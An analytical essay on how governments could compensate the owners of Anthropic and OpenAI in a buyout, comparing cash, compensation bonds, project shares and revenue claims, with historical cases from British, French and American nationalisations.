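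Central banks might not hold down government borrowing costs as they did during the pandemic, when the Federal Reserve kept rates low by buying about $3 trillion of government bonds. In December 2026 investors expected both the Fed and the European Central Bank to raise rates because inflation was too high. A central bank that bought bonds to pay for AI companies would be working against its own efforts to lower inflation. HM Treasury reports that borrowing costs in all the G7 countries are at or near their highest for decades.

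The same lenders are financing AI construction. In October 2025 Meta alone sold $30 billion of bonds, largely to pay for data centres. A rise of 0.19 percentage points in interest rates would add only about $2 billion a year to the interest on $1 trillion of such debt, so higher rates would probably not stop much building. A training ban could stop much more, because many data centres depend on the labs' promises to rent them. Lenders to those data centres would want to know whether the project intended to keep the rental contracts. The loans would be safer if the labs' public owners backed those contracts. Cancelling them could leave lenders with large losses just as governments were asking them to buy more bonds.

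The cost of borrowing and the price of the labs also tend to move together. Strategists quoted by Morningstar attribute part of the fall in bond yields after mid-November to investors selling shares. On 25 November, when Anthropic's shares were at their lowest, the two labs would have cost about $2.6 trillion and the United States could borrow for ten years at about 4.85 per cent, so the interest would have been $126 billion a year. By 3 December the price was $3.4 trillion and the rate 5.06 per cent, which raised the interest to $172 billion. Governments that waited for a crash in AI shares might save on both the price and the interest, but they would also have to deal with the data-centre loans that the crash had made unsafe.

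## Paying owners in government bonds

Governments could give bonds directly to the labs' owners instead of selling $3 trillion of bonds to investors. Britain and France paid for most of their large nationalisations this way. A law transfers the shares to the state on a set day, and the owners receive compensation bonds. Each bond has a face value (the sum the government will repay), a yearly interest rate on that sum, and a maturity (the repayment date).

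Paying owners in bonds adds as much to government debt as paying them in cash. Suppose an owner's shares are worth $100. To pay cash, the government sells a $100 bond to an investor and gives the owner the money. To pay in bonds, it gives the owner the $100 bond. Either way, it owes $100 more and pays the same interest. At 4.5 per cent, the reference case still costs $135 billion a year.

The law may classify the two transactions differently. The Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, ruled in *Décision n° 81−132 DC du 16 janvier 1982* (1982) that giving bonds to former shareholders did not count as borrowing under the budget rules of the time. The United States would find it harder to make this distinction, because its legal limit on federal debt covers nearly everything the Treasury owes. Congress raised that limit to $41.1 trillion in 2025, and the debt it covers has passed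 $40 trillion.

If the government pays owners in bonds, it doesn't need to find buyers for $3 trillion of new bonds on the day of the purchase. But many owners would soon sell. Venture funds have to return money to their own investors, and employees with most of their wealth in one bond would probably want to diversify. If owners sold a third of the bonds in the first year, that would be $1 trillion, about half of what the American government already borrows in a year. The government could forbid early sales, but that would make the bonds worth less.

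The other difference is that the law sets the terms. An investor at an auction can refuse a bond that pays too little, but the owner of a nationalised company has to take it.

### Face value and real value

Suppose the government gives an owner a 20-year bond with a face value of $100 that pays 3 per cent, when similar bonds pay 4.5 per cent. Its value is:

- Interest: $3 a year for 20 years, worth about $39 today
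- Repayment: $100 in 20 years, worth about $41 today
- Total: about $80

The owner has lost a fifth of the price, even though the bond's face value is $100. In the reference case, bonds like this would have a face value of $3 trillion and a market value of about $2.4 trillion. The government would pay $90 billion a year in interest instead of $135 billion, and the whole saving would come from the former owners. To pay them in full with 3 per cent bonds, it would have to issue about $3.7 trillion at face value.

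A longer maturity makes the loss bigger. The same 3 per cent bond would be worth about $93 if the government repaid the principal after five years, and $67 if it never did.

American courts measure just compensation in money, so they would probably value the bonds at what they could be sold for. In the *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases* (1974), the Supreme Court let Congress take over the lines of bankrupt railways and pay largely in securities, because the railways could still sue the government for any shortfall. A low interest rate would therefore save the United States little if the owners went to court. European governments have more freedom, as *Lithgow* showed, but owners there could still challenge a very low rate as a hidden cut in the price.

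### Britain after 1945

Britain used a different pricing method for each of its first big nationalisations. The first was the Bank of England, in March 1946. Hewitt's *A balancing act in public ownership* (2026) notes that it was the first of eight under the post-war Labour government and the only one that no later government even partly reversed. The price was meant to preserve the owners' income. According to the Bank of England (2020), its 17,000 shareholders received £400 of 3 per cent government stock for every £100 of Bank stock. That paid £12 a year, the same as the Bank's long-standing dividend. *The compensation of Bank of England stockholders*, a letter to a socialist magazine, put the recent market price at £382. By that figure, the owners received about 5 per cent more than the market price.

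This method is simple, but it would give the owners of an AI lab nothing, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI pays a dividend.

For coal, a tribunal set one "global sum" for the whole industry, which Hansard (1950), the official record of Parliament, gives as £164.66 million. A minister confirmed in Hansard (1946) that the tribunal had not published an estimate of future profits or the multiple it had applied to them. A tribunal for the AI labs might also find it convenient to withhold these figures, since it could then set a price without saying how likely it thought AGI was, but the owners would have no way to check its reasoning.

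After the global sum was set, valuers still had to divide it among hundreds of companies and value the companies' other assets separately. The state took over the mines in January 1947, but by March 1950 it had paid only about £35 million, according to yearly figures in Hansard (1953). The final bill was £388 million, more than twice the global sum (Hansard, 1973). The state paid most of it in government stock. The first issue, in June 1950, carried 3.5 per cent interest and was due for repayment in 1977–80.

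The government valued the railways by their share prices, using the average over six trading days in early November 1946, with a test against prices before the 1945 election (Hansard, 1946). The owners received £927 million of British Transport stock, which paid 3 per cent and was due for repayment between 1978 and 1988 (Hansard, 1967). The Treasury decided that £100 of this stock was worth £100 on the day of issue. When asked for the calculation, the Chancellor said that there wasn't one, and that the Treasury had mainly looked at the prices of other government bonds (Hansard, 1948). That comparison is sensible, and probably better than a formula.

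Shareholders complained more about their income. Before the final terms were known, one MP said they would get about £25.5 million a year in interest, compared with the £43 million the government had been paying to use the railways under a wartime agreement (Hansard, 1946). *‘A very poor bag of physical assets’* (Crompton, 1996) examines the owners' argument that this was "virtual confiscation". The wartime payment is a doubtful standard because it was fixed when the railways were unusually busy. Over longer periods, payments fell by about a fifth, from £389 million of interest and dividends in 1929 to 1939 to £308 million of interest in 1948 to 1958 (Hansard, 1960).

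Inflation did far more damage. Prices had more than doubled between those two periods, so the real fall in income was closer to two-thirds. The government could choose when to repay the railway stock within its ten-year window, and it had a strong reason to wait because market rates were far above 3 per cent. Prices rose roughly thirteenfold between 1948 and 1988, so someone who held £100 of the stock until 1988 was repaid an amount that bought about as much as £7 had in 1948. The Bank of England stock had no final repayment date. The government repaid it in 2015, when £100 bought about as much as £3 had in 1946.

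The terms of the nationalisations were not the only cause of these losses. The owners could have sold their bonds at close to face value in the first weeks and bought shares in other companies. Everyone else who held British government bonds lost in the same way. The railways were also losing money by the late 1950s, so railway shares might have done even worse. But many owners kept the bonds, and taxpayers paid much less in real terms than the original price.

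### France in 1982

France nationalised five industrial groups, two financial companies and several dozen banks in 1982. The government had considered tying the owners' compensation to the companies' future performance, according to the Multinational Monitor (1981), but it chose bonds.

France's first pricing formula passed parliament in December 1981, but the Conseil constitutionnel struck it down a month later. The formula based half of a listed company's value on its average share price over three years, a quarter on its book value, and a quarter on ten times its average profit.

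The court accepted that a formula could be approximate, but found that this one treated owners unequally and often paid them too little. It used share prices that were up to four years old and not adjusted for inflation. Averaging prices over three years also favoured companies whose shares had fallen over those whose shares had risen. The book values and profits left out subsidiaries, so the result depended on how a company organised its accounts. The owners also lost their dividends for 1981.

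The government returned with a new formula within days. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (1982) sets out the changes.

| | First formula | Revised formula |
|---|---|---|
| Share price | Average for 1978 to 1980, with a weight of one half | Best monthly average from October 1980 to March 1981 |
| Book value and profit | A quarter each | Not used |
| Dividend | Nothing for 1981 | An amount equal to the 1980 dividend |
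| Inflation | No adjustment | 14 per cent added |
| Cost of the listed companies | 28.8 billion francs | 35.1 billion francs |

The ruling therefore raised the price of the listed companies by about 22 per cent. Including the unlisted banks, the total was 41 to 43 billion francs. Public bodies already owned 15 to 20 per cent of the shares and mostly would not exchange them, so the cost was roughly 33 to 37 billion.

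The first formula would have been much harsher on an AI lab. At the first-day close, half of Anthropic's market value is $875 billion, and a quarter of its estimated book value is about $63 billion. Anthropic has no profits, so the part of the formula that multiplies profits by ten adds nothing. The total is about $940 billion, little more than half of the market price. The revised formula would suit a lab better once its shares had traded for several months.

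The court had no objection to the bonds themselves, because it considered their terms close enough to cash. Owners could sell them on the stock exchange at once. The interest rate followed the yield on long-term government bonds and changed every six months. The state would repay a fifteenth of the bonds each year, choosing them by lottery.

The variable interest rate protected the owners from what had happened in Britain. Some members of the French parliament had wanted a guaranteed minimum of 11 per cent, but it wasn't needed in the first few years. According to a 1985 report by the Sénat, the upper house, the rate was 16.62 per cent in July 1982 and still 11.89 per cent three years later.

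That protection was expensive for the state. The bonds for the five industrial groups had a face value of 18.5 billion francs. By July 1985 the state had paid 12.8 billion on these and two smaller deals, of which 9.1 billion was interest. If the rate had then stayed at 11.89 per cent until the last repayment in 1997, the bonds for the five groups would have cost about 38 billion francs, twice their face value. French rates later fell, so the true figure was probably somewhat lower. Much of the interest only made up for inflation, so the real cost was well below twice the face value.

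The government had hoped the companies would pay for their own nationalisation through a yearly levy. But many of the industrial groups were losing money, and together they paid only about 100 million francs a year. The Sénat's report calls the levy an accounting device, because whatever the companies paid reduced the dividends the state received as their owner. One of the few profitable groups, the Compagnie générale d'électricité, paid the levy and then got 60 million francs of new capital from the state to make up for it.

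The bonds cost less than funding the state companies. *Aspects financiers des nationalisations* (Vessillier, 1983) put the cost of compensation at almost 10 billion francs in 1983, while the enlarged public sector, including older state companies, needed more than 75 billion for losses and investment. Governments that bought the AI labs could easily spend more on funding them than on compensating their owners, given how much the labs have promised to spend on computing.

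Few of the companies stayed in state ownership for long. A new government began selling them in 1986, which eased the budget, as Encaoua and Santini (1989) describe in *Les privatisations en France*. Saint-Gobain, which had cost more than any of the other industrial groups, was among the first sold. The state still had more than ten years left to repay the bonds.

Some foreign owners avoided bonds. The American company ITT sold its French telephone business to the state for 215 million francs in cash. Honeywell negotiated a price of $150 million for part of its stake in a computer company, and a rise in the dollar before the payment date added about 110 million francs to the bill. Foreign investors in the AI labs, such as SoftBank, might also demand cash, especially if they could threaten to go to court at home. French shareholders who sued in Belgium lost. In *'ACSYNGO' v Compagnie de Saint-Gobain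 (France) SA* (1986), the Commercial Court of Namur found the compensation adequate and said that it did not have to be proportionate to the real value of the assets.

After its nationalisations of the 1970s, Portugal gave large owners bonds that paid less and ran longer than those it gave small owners. *From market to state* (2011) concludes that large holders lost, small shareholders gained, and the compensation was roughly fair on average. An American court would be very unlikely to let a government give an AI lab's founders worse terms than its small shareholders.

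### Bonds from several governments

In a joint project, several governments would have to decide how much of the bond debt each one owed. Britain and France did not have to do this because each issued its own bonds.

The simplest legal arrangement is for each country to issue bonds for its own part of the price. If the nine founding members in MacAskill's plan advanced the whole price, someone with $1,000 of shares would receive about $776 of American bonds and $224 of bonds from the other eight countries, in up to eight currencies. Each country would have to pay its own market interest rate, because bonds paying the same rate would differ in value. At late November's borrowing costs, a ten-year bond paying 4.5 per cent would be worth about 95 per cent of its face value if Britain issued it and 110 per cent if Germany did. Many owners would sell the foreign bonds immediately.

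The project could instead issue a single bond guaranteed by its members. France did something like this on a national scale. Under the Sénat's text of the 1982 bill, a special public agency issued the industrial bonds with a state guarantee.

The best recent example of several countries borrowing together is the EU. In July 2020 its leaders agreed to borrow up to €750 billion, or about €807 billion in current prices, for recovery from the pandemic. The European Commission sells the bonds in the EU's name and must repay them from the EU budget by 2058. As security, the member states let the EU ask them for up to an extra 0.6 per cent of national income a year. If one country doesn't pay, the Commission can temporarily ask the others for more, but never beyond each country's own limit, so Germany can't end up owing the whole debt.

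Investors have readily bought these bonds, though the EU pays somewhat higher interest rates than Germany does. All 27 countries had to approve the plan, and the EU did not sell the first bonds until eleven months after its leaders' agreement. The leaders also postponed deciding which new revenues would repay the debt. In December 2025 they agreed to borrow another €90 billion for Ukraine at no cost to the Czech Republic, Hungary or Slovakia, so joint borrowing does not need every member to take part.

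A limited guarantee of this kind would work less well for an AI project, because one member is so much larger than the rest. If each founder guaranteed 125 per cent of its part, and countries owing up to a fifth of the debt stopped paying, the others could cover the whole debt. But the United States would owe more than three-quarters, and if it stopped paying, the other eight could cover only 28 per cent of the total. Investors would therefore treat the bond as mostly American.

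With an unlimited guarantee, every member would be liable for the full $3 trillion. Germany would take on a liability about as large as all its existing public debt in return for a few per cent of the project. Its parliament would probably refuse, and its constitutional court might too.

It may be easier for the United States to issue all the bonds and collect yearly payments from its partners. The owners would get one familiar bond in one currency. The American government would carry the risk that a partner left the project and stopped paying, though it could take back that partner's share. The partners' promises to pay could also be easy to overlook in their national accounts. France's auditors already list the state's commitments to the EU among four significant problems with its accounts, according to FIPECO, a French website on public finance.

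### If AGI arrives or the project fails

Bonds from the 1940s lost their value to inflation. If the project succeeded and AGI pushed up interest rates, compensation bonds for AI labs could also lose value, because the market price of existing fixed-rate bonds falls when rates rise.

The table below assumes a 20-year bond that pays 4.5 per cent and a change in market rates after five years. The last column gives the yearly interest on $3 trillion if the bonds instead follow the market rate, as the French bonds did. The 31 per cent rate is the earlier example of one that might accompany growth of 30 per cent a year.

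| Market rate after five years | Value of a $100 fixed-rate bond | Yearly interest at a changing rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | $100 | $135 billion |
| 10% | $58 | $300 billion |
| 31% | $16 | $930 billion |

With a fixed rate, the former owners would have given up shares that might have made them very rich, and the bonds they got in return would have fallen sharply in value. Bonds linked to inflation would not help much, because the rise would be in real interest rates. The owners' best protection is to sell the bonds early and buy something that would gain from AGI, such as shares in chip makers, so they have good reason to insist on bonds they can sell from the first day.

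If the bonds paid a floating rate, governments would bear the cost, but they might be able to afford it if they could tax the new income. After five years of 30 per cent growth, the American economy would be 3.7 times as large, and annual interest of $930 billion would be about 0.8 per cent of GDP, compared with 0.4 per cent for $135 billion today. It would be more dangerous if investors expected AGI and pushed rates to 10 per cent several years before any growth appeared. Governments would then owe an extra $165 billion a year on these bonds alone, with no new revenue to pay it.

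If the project failed, bondholders would lose nothing as long as the governments kept paying. Taxpayers would owe $3 trillion for companies that might be worth very little. At 4.5 per cent, they would pay $2.7 trillion in interest over 20 years before repaying any principal.

Governments might try to avoid this by making the project responsible for the debt, as Britain did with its nationalised industries. The National Coal Board had to treat the £388 million of compensation as a loan from the government, and the British Transport Commission, which ran the railways, had to pay the interest on the railway stock. The railways could not afford this, and the Treasury took over the debt under a 1962 law.

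Making an AI project pay the interest on the bonds would do harm even if the project never missed a payment. To earn $135 billion a year for its former owners, it would need to keep selling models and releasing better ones. If governments want the project to be able to stop when a system looks dangerous, they should pay the interest from their own budgets.

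## Paying owners in shares of the joint project

Governments could avoid spending cash or taking on new debt by paying the labs' owners in shares of the joint project. An Anthropic shareholder, for example, would exchange their stake in Anthropic for a stake in the organisation that replaced it. Companies often buy each other this way. The former owners' returns would still depend on whether AGI made a great deal of money.

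### The exchange ratio

The exchange ratio is the number of new shares that an owner receives for each old one, and it depends on what each side contributes. In the reference case, the owners contribute labs worth $3 trillion. If governments add $1 trillion of new public money, the project starts out worth $4 trillion, and the former owners are due 75 per cent of it. Suppose the project issues 40 billion shares at $100 each:

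- Anthropic's owners: $1.75 trillion ÷ $100 = 17.5 billion shares, or 43.75 per cent
- OpenAI's owners: $1.25 trillion ÷ $100 = 12.5 billion shares, or 31.25 per cent
- Governments: $1 trillion ÷ $100 = 10 billion shares, or 25 per cent

Each of Anthropic's 18 billion shares would become about 0.97 project shares, and unvested staff awards could convert at the same ratio.

Dividing the shares between the two labs doesn't require knowing what AGI is worth. If investors have valued both labs at twice their true worth, Anthropic's owners are still due 17.5 shares for every 12.5 that go to OpenAI's. The split with the governments depends more on the labs' valuation, because the governments' $1 trillion in cash is worth the same whatever happens to AI. If the governments thought the labs were worth only $1.5 trillion, they would offer the labs' owners 60 per cent of the shares.

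Even so, a mistake would cost governments much less than in a cash purchase. The table assumes that they add $1 trillion in either case and that this money keeps its value.

| True value of the labs | Governments' result after paying $3 trillion in cash | Governments' result after a share exchange | Value of the former owners' project shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.6 trillion | Loss of $2.4 trillion | Loss of $0.6 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
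| $3 trillion | No gain or loss | No gain or loss | $3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | Gain of $7 trillion | Gain of $1.75 trillion | $8.25 trillion |

The $4 trillion figure assumes that the project will try to earn as much as the labs would have. If it sold access so cheaply that the labs' value halved, the whole project would be worth $2.5 trillion, and the former owners would have less than $3 trillion even if they held every share. Because compensation depends on the owners' loss, the project would probably have to pay them something besides shares.

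### The 23 per cent in MacAskill's plan

MacAskill's plan, in a January 2026 Forethought note, leaves much less room for private owners. He models it on Intelsat, which governments created in the 1960s to build a worldwide satellite network. Intelsat's members voted roughly in proportion to their investment in the system and their use of it, and they earned a return on their money. MacAskill would open only the 23 per cent of equity set aside for later buyers to companies and individuals, and only countries would vote.

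MacAskill would hire the labs, so he doesn't need to set aside shares for their owners. In a buyout, the owners would be due $3 trillion, and 23 per cent of the project would be worth that much only if the whole project were worth about $13 trillion. Governments could reach that total by adding $10 trillion of new money, more than the US government spends in a year. Otherwise, investors would have to value a monopoly on AGI at more than four times the labs' current price. If the project were worth $4 trillion, the 23 per cent would come to $920 billion, less than a third of what the owners are due. Giving the owners the full 23 per cent would also leave nothing for France, India or any other country that wanted to buy a share later.

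Governments could keep the votes and give up more of the profits. The former owners would then hold 75 per cent of the project in non-voting shares, much like those Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic. But dividing the other 25 per cent in MacAskill's proportions would give the United States only about 17 per cent of the profits and the eight other founding members 5 per cent between them. Voters might not see why they should put $1 trillion into a project that would pay most of its profits to Anthropic's and OpenAI's investors.

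The owners could instead take the 23 per cent as part payment and receive the other $2.08 trillion in cash, bonds or claims on future revenue. Borrowing that much at 4.5 per cent would cost about $94 billion a year, compared with $135 billion for the full price. This looks like the easiest way to fit a buyout into MacAskill's plan, but it saves much less than paying entirely in shares.

Paying owners in shares would also upset MacAskill's balance of votes. He requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, so that the United States can't make them alone with its 52 per cent. If private owners held the whole 23 per cent and their shares weren't counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 per cent, or 67.5 per cent of the vote, just over the two-thirds threshold. The only remaining check would be MacAskill's second rule, that two-thirds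 of the founding members must also agree.

Investors would probably pay less for these shares because the treaty is temporary. Under MacAskill's draft, members would settle permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. Governments could therefore rewrite shareholders' rights soon after the shares became most valuable.

### Conrail

In the 1970s, the owners of several American railways had to accept shares in a public rescue project. Eight large railways in the Northeast and Midwest had gone bankrupt, and Congress decided to combine the parts worth keeping into a new company, Conrail, with heavy public funding. The old companies would hand over their lines in return for Conrail securities and a limited amount of government-backed debt. Congress left a special court to decide afterwards whether this was enough, because the trains had to keep running and a valuation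 could take years.

People with claims on Penn Central, the largest of the eight, argued that this was a taking of private property and that the government had to pay for it in cash. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument by seven votes to two in the *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases* (1974). The Court treated the law as a bankruptcy reorganisation, in which creditors often have to accept securities, and relied on the owners' right to sue for any shortfall.

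The Court did not decide whether shares would be acceptable in an ordinary taking, the question a financially healthy AI lab would raise. But it called the idea that the whole price must be paid in cash "extremely questionable" and noted that none of its decisions had ruled out other forms of payment. Governments that paid in project shares would have a respectable argument in an American court, as long as the owners could still claim cash for any shortfall.

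In 1976 Congress strengthened the owners' protection by adding "certificates of value", which the US government fully guaranteed under *45 USC 746*. According to the Office of Management and Budget's *Proposed Settlement of Penn Central Litigation* (1980), a set of papers for President Carter, the special court would value each railway's property as of the transfer date, 1 April 1976, and that sum would then grow by 8 per cent a year. By the end of 1987 at the latest, the government would pay the owner that sum minus the market value of the owner's Conrail securities.

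Suppose the court valued a railway's property at $100. After five years, the guaranteed sum would be about $147. The certificate would pay $87 if the owner's Conrail securities were worth $60 by then, and the full $147 if they were worth nothing.

Such a guarantee would have to come from governments, because the labs' owners would need the money most if the joint project had failed and could not pay. Penn Central, a railway, bought the assets of the bankrupt New Haven railway partly with 950,000 of its own shares. The deal valued each share at $87.50, but the price had fallen to $63.38 by the time of the transfer. A lower court, quoted in Justia's text of the *New Haven Inclusion Cases* (1970), complained that "the seller is asked to gamble on the future of Penn Central". The court's solution was for Penn Central to make up any shortfall in cash in 1978, but Penn Central filed for bankruptcy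 in June 1970.

The Conrail transfer went ahead on schedule in April 1976, but the argument over the price took more than four years. Penn Central had supplied about 80 per cent of the property. The government valued that property at about $500 million, while Penn Central asked for about $12 billion. The case was costing the government about $20 million a year, and its lawyers did not expect a final decision until the mid-1980s. They thought the court would probably set a value above $1.5 billion.

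Penn Central wanted to settle because it needed cash to buy another company. According to the Office of Management and Budget, it was unlikely to accept less than about $1.36 billion, the amount it needed to redeem all the securities it had issued when it came out of bankruptcy. The Eno Center for Transportation's *1980 Briefing for President Carter on the Proposed Penn Central Settlement* records that the two sides agreed on $1.46 billion in November 1980. With interest, the government owed roughly $2.1 billion. Penn Central's debts and plans influenced the final value at least as much as any theory of what a bankrupt railway was worth.

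Conrail's shares were worthless by then, and under the planned terms Penn Central would hand them over without charge. The government wanted the shares so it could reorganise Conrail without facing a second round of claims. Conrail made its first operating profit in 1981. In a briefing for Congress, Thompson (1985) attributes the recovery to several changes, including looser price regulation, temporary wage cuts and cutting staff from about 100,000 to 40,000.

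In March 1987, the government sold its 85 per cent of Conrail to the public for $1.65 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Eager Investors Buy Conrail Stock, Drive Up Price* (1987). Goldman Sachs, which managed the sale, puts the total at $1.875 billion, including some of Conrail's cash. The sale recovered a small part of the more than $7 billion that the U.S. Congress said the government had invested in rail service in the region. Although Conrail was profitable, it had been hard to value, and seven months before the sale *Economic Viability of Conrail* (Dayton, 1986) estimated that the government's shares were worth between $1.2 billion and $4.9 billion.

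Penn Central probably lost nothing by giving up its shares before the recovery. If it had kept both the shares and its certificates, the guaranteed sum would have grown to about $3.4 billion by March 1987. All of Conrail was worth only about $1.9 billion at the sale price, so the recovery would have reduced the cash the government owed Penn Central without increasing the total the company received.

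The same guarantee would be very generous to the owners of an AI lab. Suppose they received 75 per cent of the project and a certificate for $3 trillion that grew by 4.5 per cent a year. After five years, the guaranteed sum would be about $3.7 trillion. If their shares were then worth $1 trillion, governments would owe them $2.7 trillion in cash. If the shares were worth $9 trillion, the owners would keep all of it. They would do at least as well as if they had taken government bonds, and might do far better. A fair exchange would therefore give them fewer shares or guarantee only part of the price.

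### Shareholders and the pressure to move faster

The main objection to project shares is that private owners would want the project to make money quickly, while a main reason for having the project is that it could slow down. Conrail's history lends some support to this worry. Some of its directors were federal appointees, but the U.S. Supreme Court said they had the same duty as the others, to run the company at a profit for its shareholders. A treaty could give the directors of an AI project different duties, but it would need to state them clearly.

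At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a one-year pause would reduce the value of a $4 trillion project by about $360 billion. Former owners with 75 per cent of the shares would bear about $270 billion of that loss. Some would surely hire lobbyists and lawyers, and many would be pension funds whose members vote.

Non-voting shares would stop the owners from choosing directors or dismissing a cautious manager, but they would do little about lobbying. The governments would also still have their own interest in profit. With 52 per cent of the project, the United States would lose about $190 billion from the same one-year pause, and a government that already borrows $2 trillion a year might well find that hard to accept. Removing the private owners would therefore reduce the pressure against a pause without ending it.

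Another reply is to cap what each share can earn, as OpenAI once did. In the earlier example with three outcomes, a lab was worth $1.44 trillion, mostly because of a 10 per cent chance of being worth $10 trillion. If its owners could receive at most $2 trillion in present value, their claim would be worth $0.64 trillion. They would have much less to gain from a reckless attempt at AGI, but governments would need another $0.8 trillion to pay them in full.

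A cap fixed in dollars would still give the owners a reason to hurry, because they would rather receive the money in five years than in fifteen. Governments could let the cap rise each year by the return that investors require. The owners would then lose little from a delay if the project eventually earned enough to reach the cap. This would be expensive, since a cap that rises by 10 per cent a year doubles in a little over seven years.

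Shareholders would also have some reason to be careful. A pension fund with project shares would own many other assets that an AI catastrophe would destroy, and its members would be among the victims. But the same is true of Anthropic's and OpenAI's investors today, and the labs still race each other. Bonds are clearly better on this point, as long as governments pay the interest from their own budgets.

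### Bostrom's open investment model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes a model that keeps private shareholders, so no buyout is needed. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, one or more companies would develop AGI, people and governments worldwide would buy their shares, and governments would set the rules. No government would have to raise $3 trillion, because private investors and existing public funds would supply the capital.

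In Bostrom's example with a single American company, everyone can buy ordinary shares with one vote each. Shares with ten or a thousand votes are open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, though founders might also receive some of the thousand-vote shares. A single foreign country might own up to 20 per cent. The host government promises not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom hopes that powerful people in many countries would then have money at stake and defend the arrangement. Rival countries might also feel less need to race if they owned part of the leading company.

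Bostrom argues that worldwide share ownership would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude almost 96 per cent of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. He estimates about 0.96 for the American project and perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, both of which are extremely unequal. The comparison is also of little use for judging MacAskill's plan, which would give 5 per cent of the equity to countries in proportion to their populations, whether or not their people could afford shares.

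Anthropic's listing has since moved the industry towards his model, but it gave public investors a much larger share of the profits than of control, which stayed with the founders.

The main weakness of Bostrom's model is that several competing companies would still have reason to hurry, and preventing such a race is what a joint project should do best. For people who worry about this, Bostrom suggests that the government could license one company and close or merge the others. Anthropic, for example, could buy OpenAI without any public money by issuing about 12.9 billion new Anthropic shares at the first-day closing price. OpenAI's owners would then hold about 42 per cent of the combined company. If OpenAI refused to sell, though, the government would have to ban its frontier training, and its owners would make the same claims for compensation as in a buyout.

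The promise not to nationalise would also protect investors less than it seems to, because the government could still halt development on safety grounds. In the discussion of compensation, a training ban removed 80 per cent of the imaginary lab's value without changing its ownership. Other countries might object that most of the tax on the company's profits would go to the United States, which Bostrom accepts would be a reason for them to prefer something like Intelsat.

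### Donated stakes

In 2026, American politicians discussed a much smaller change, in which the labs would give the public some of their shares. In April, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI companies and could pay its returns to American households. On 5 June, President Trump said there were ideas under which the American public "essentially becomes a partner with the companies" (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). White House officials had reportedly been discussing a donation of shares with Sam Altman for more than a year.

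In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) reported that Altman had suggested that the leading AI companies each give 5 per cent of their equity to American public funds. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed in June that the government take 50 per cent of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump said that the two of them were not "that far apart" on certain economic matters.

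| Proposal | Value in the reference case | Value per American household |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | $150 billion | About $1,100 |
| 50 per cent | $1.5 trillion | About $11,000 |

These figures are share values, and households would not receive that much cash. Neither lab pays a dividend, but if the fund sold 4 per cent of a $150 billion holding each year, it could pay each household about $44 a year.

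A donated stake costs taxpayers nothing, because the company issues new shares. To give away 5 per cent, Anthropic would create about 950 million shares, and at the first-day closing price each existing share would fall from about $97 to $92. The share price has moved by three times that amount in a single day. Over the longer term, the gift would cost the owners about as much as raising the tax on their companies' profits from 21 to 25 per cent. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) suggests that companies might find donating a stake cheaper than punitive regulation or a forced break-up, and describes a small public stake as possible "political insurance".

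Sanders's proposal would cost the owners far more. If a law forced the labs to hand over half their equity, the owners would ask for $1.5 trillion in just compensation, and the government would have to persuade the courts that the law was a tax.

Donated shares would give the public very little control. Kalash would limit or suspend the shares' voting rights and hold them in a fund separate from any ministry that regulates or buys AI, because a government that owns part of a company may be less willing to investigate it. Even voting shares would not give the public much control at Anthropic, because the founders could still outvote the fund.

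The conflict of interest grows with the stake. If a training ban removed 80 per cent of the labs' value, a fund that owned 5 per cent of the labs would lose $120 billion in the reference case, and one that owned 50 per cent would lose $1.2 trillion. A government that owned half of the labs would have a strong financial reason to delay a ban it believed was necessary.

A donated stake would also belong to one country and would not benefit the others in a joint project. If that project later bought the labs at the reference price, Germany, Britain and the other members would help pay the American fund $150 billion for shares it had received for free.

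## Paying owners from future revenue

Project shares give the labs' former owners a stake for as long as the project lasts. A revenue claim is narrower. It gives them a right to a stated part of the project's revenue, usually for a set number of years or up to a set total. Its main advantage is that governments and owners can agree on one even if they disagree about AGI.

Suppose a lab will be worth $1 trillion without AGI and $10 trillion with it. Its owners think AGI has a 20 per cent chance, so they value the lab at $2.8 trillion. The governments think the chance is 5 per cent, so they value it at $1.45 trillion. No fixed price will satisfy both, but the governments could pay $1 trillion now and promise another $9 trillion, in present value, if AGI arrives. This deal has an expected cost of $1.45 trillion under the governments' forecast and an expected value of $2.8 trillion under the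 owners', so both sides can accept it without agreeing on the probability of AGI.

Few governments could raise $9 trillion through taxes. Tying the payment to the project's revenue makes the promise easier to keep, because large payments come due only when revenue is high.

### Royalties, milestones and contingent value rights

The simplest form is a share of revenue, like an author's royalty. Revenue is harder to manipulate than profit, which a buyer can reduce by charging more costs to the business. But a share of revenue takes no account of what the business costs to run. At Damodaran's margin of 27.5 per cent, a claim on 10 per cent of revenue would take 36 per cent of operating profit. At a margin of 5 per cent, the same claim would turn the profit into a loss.

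A milestone payment, which takeover lawyers call an earnout, is a fixed sum that the buyer owes only if a specified event happens. In 2019, Johnson & Johnson agreed to buy the surgical robot maker Auris for up to $5.75 billion, including up to $2.35 billion in milestone payments. Most of these depended on approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA then changed the approval route for some of the robots, and Auris's former shareholders received none of the milestone payments (Arnold & Porter, *Efforts and Earnouts*, 2026). They sued, arguing that Johnson & Johnson had not tried hard enough to meet the milestones.

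A trial judge awarded the shareholders more than $1 billion in 2024, and Delaware's Supreme Court upheld most of that in January 2026. The part it did not uphold matters for an AI lab. The court held that the general duty of good faith did not by itself oblige the buyer to try another approval route once the one in the contract was no longer available, according to *Tips From Del. Decision Nixing Major Earnout Damages Award* (Crofton, Croke and Lin, 2026). The final judgment was about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the shareholders. That is roughly a third of the maximum earnout, and it came almost seven years after the sale.

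Governments that bought a lab would also write the safety rules, whereas Johnson & Johnson did not control its regulator. A rule that delayed a model could therefore cancel a payment that the same governments owed.

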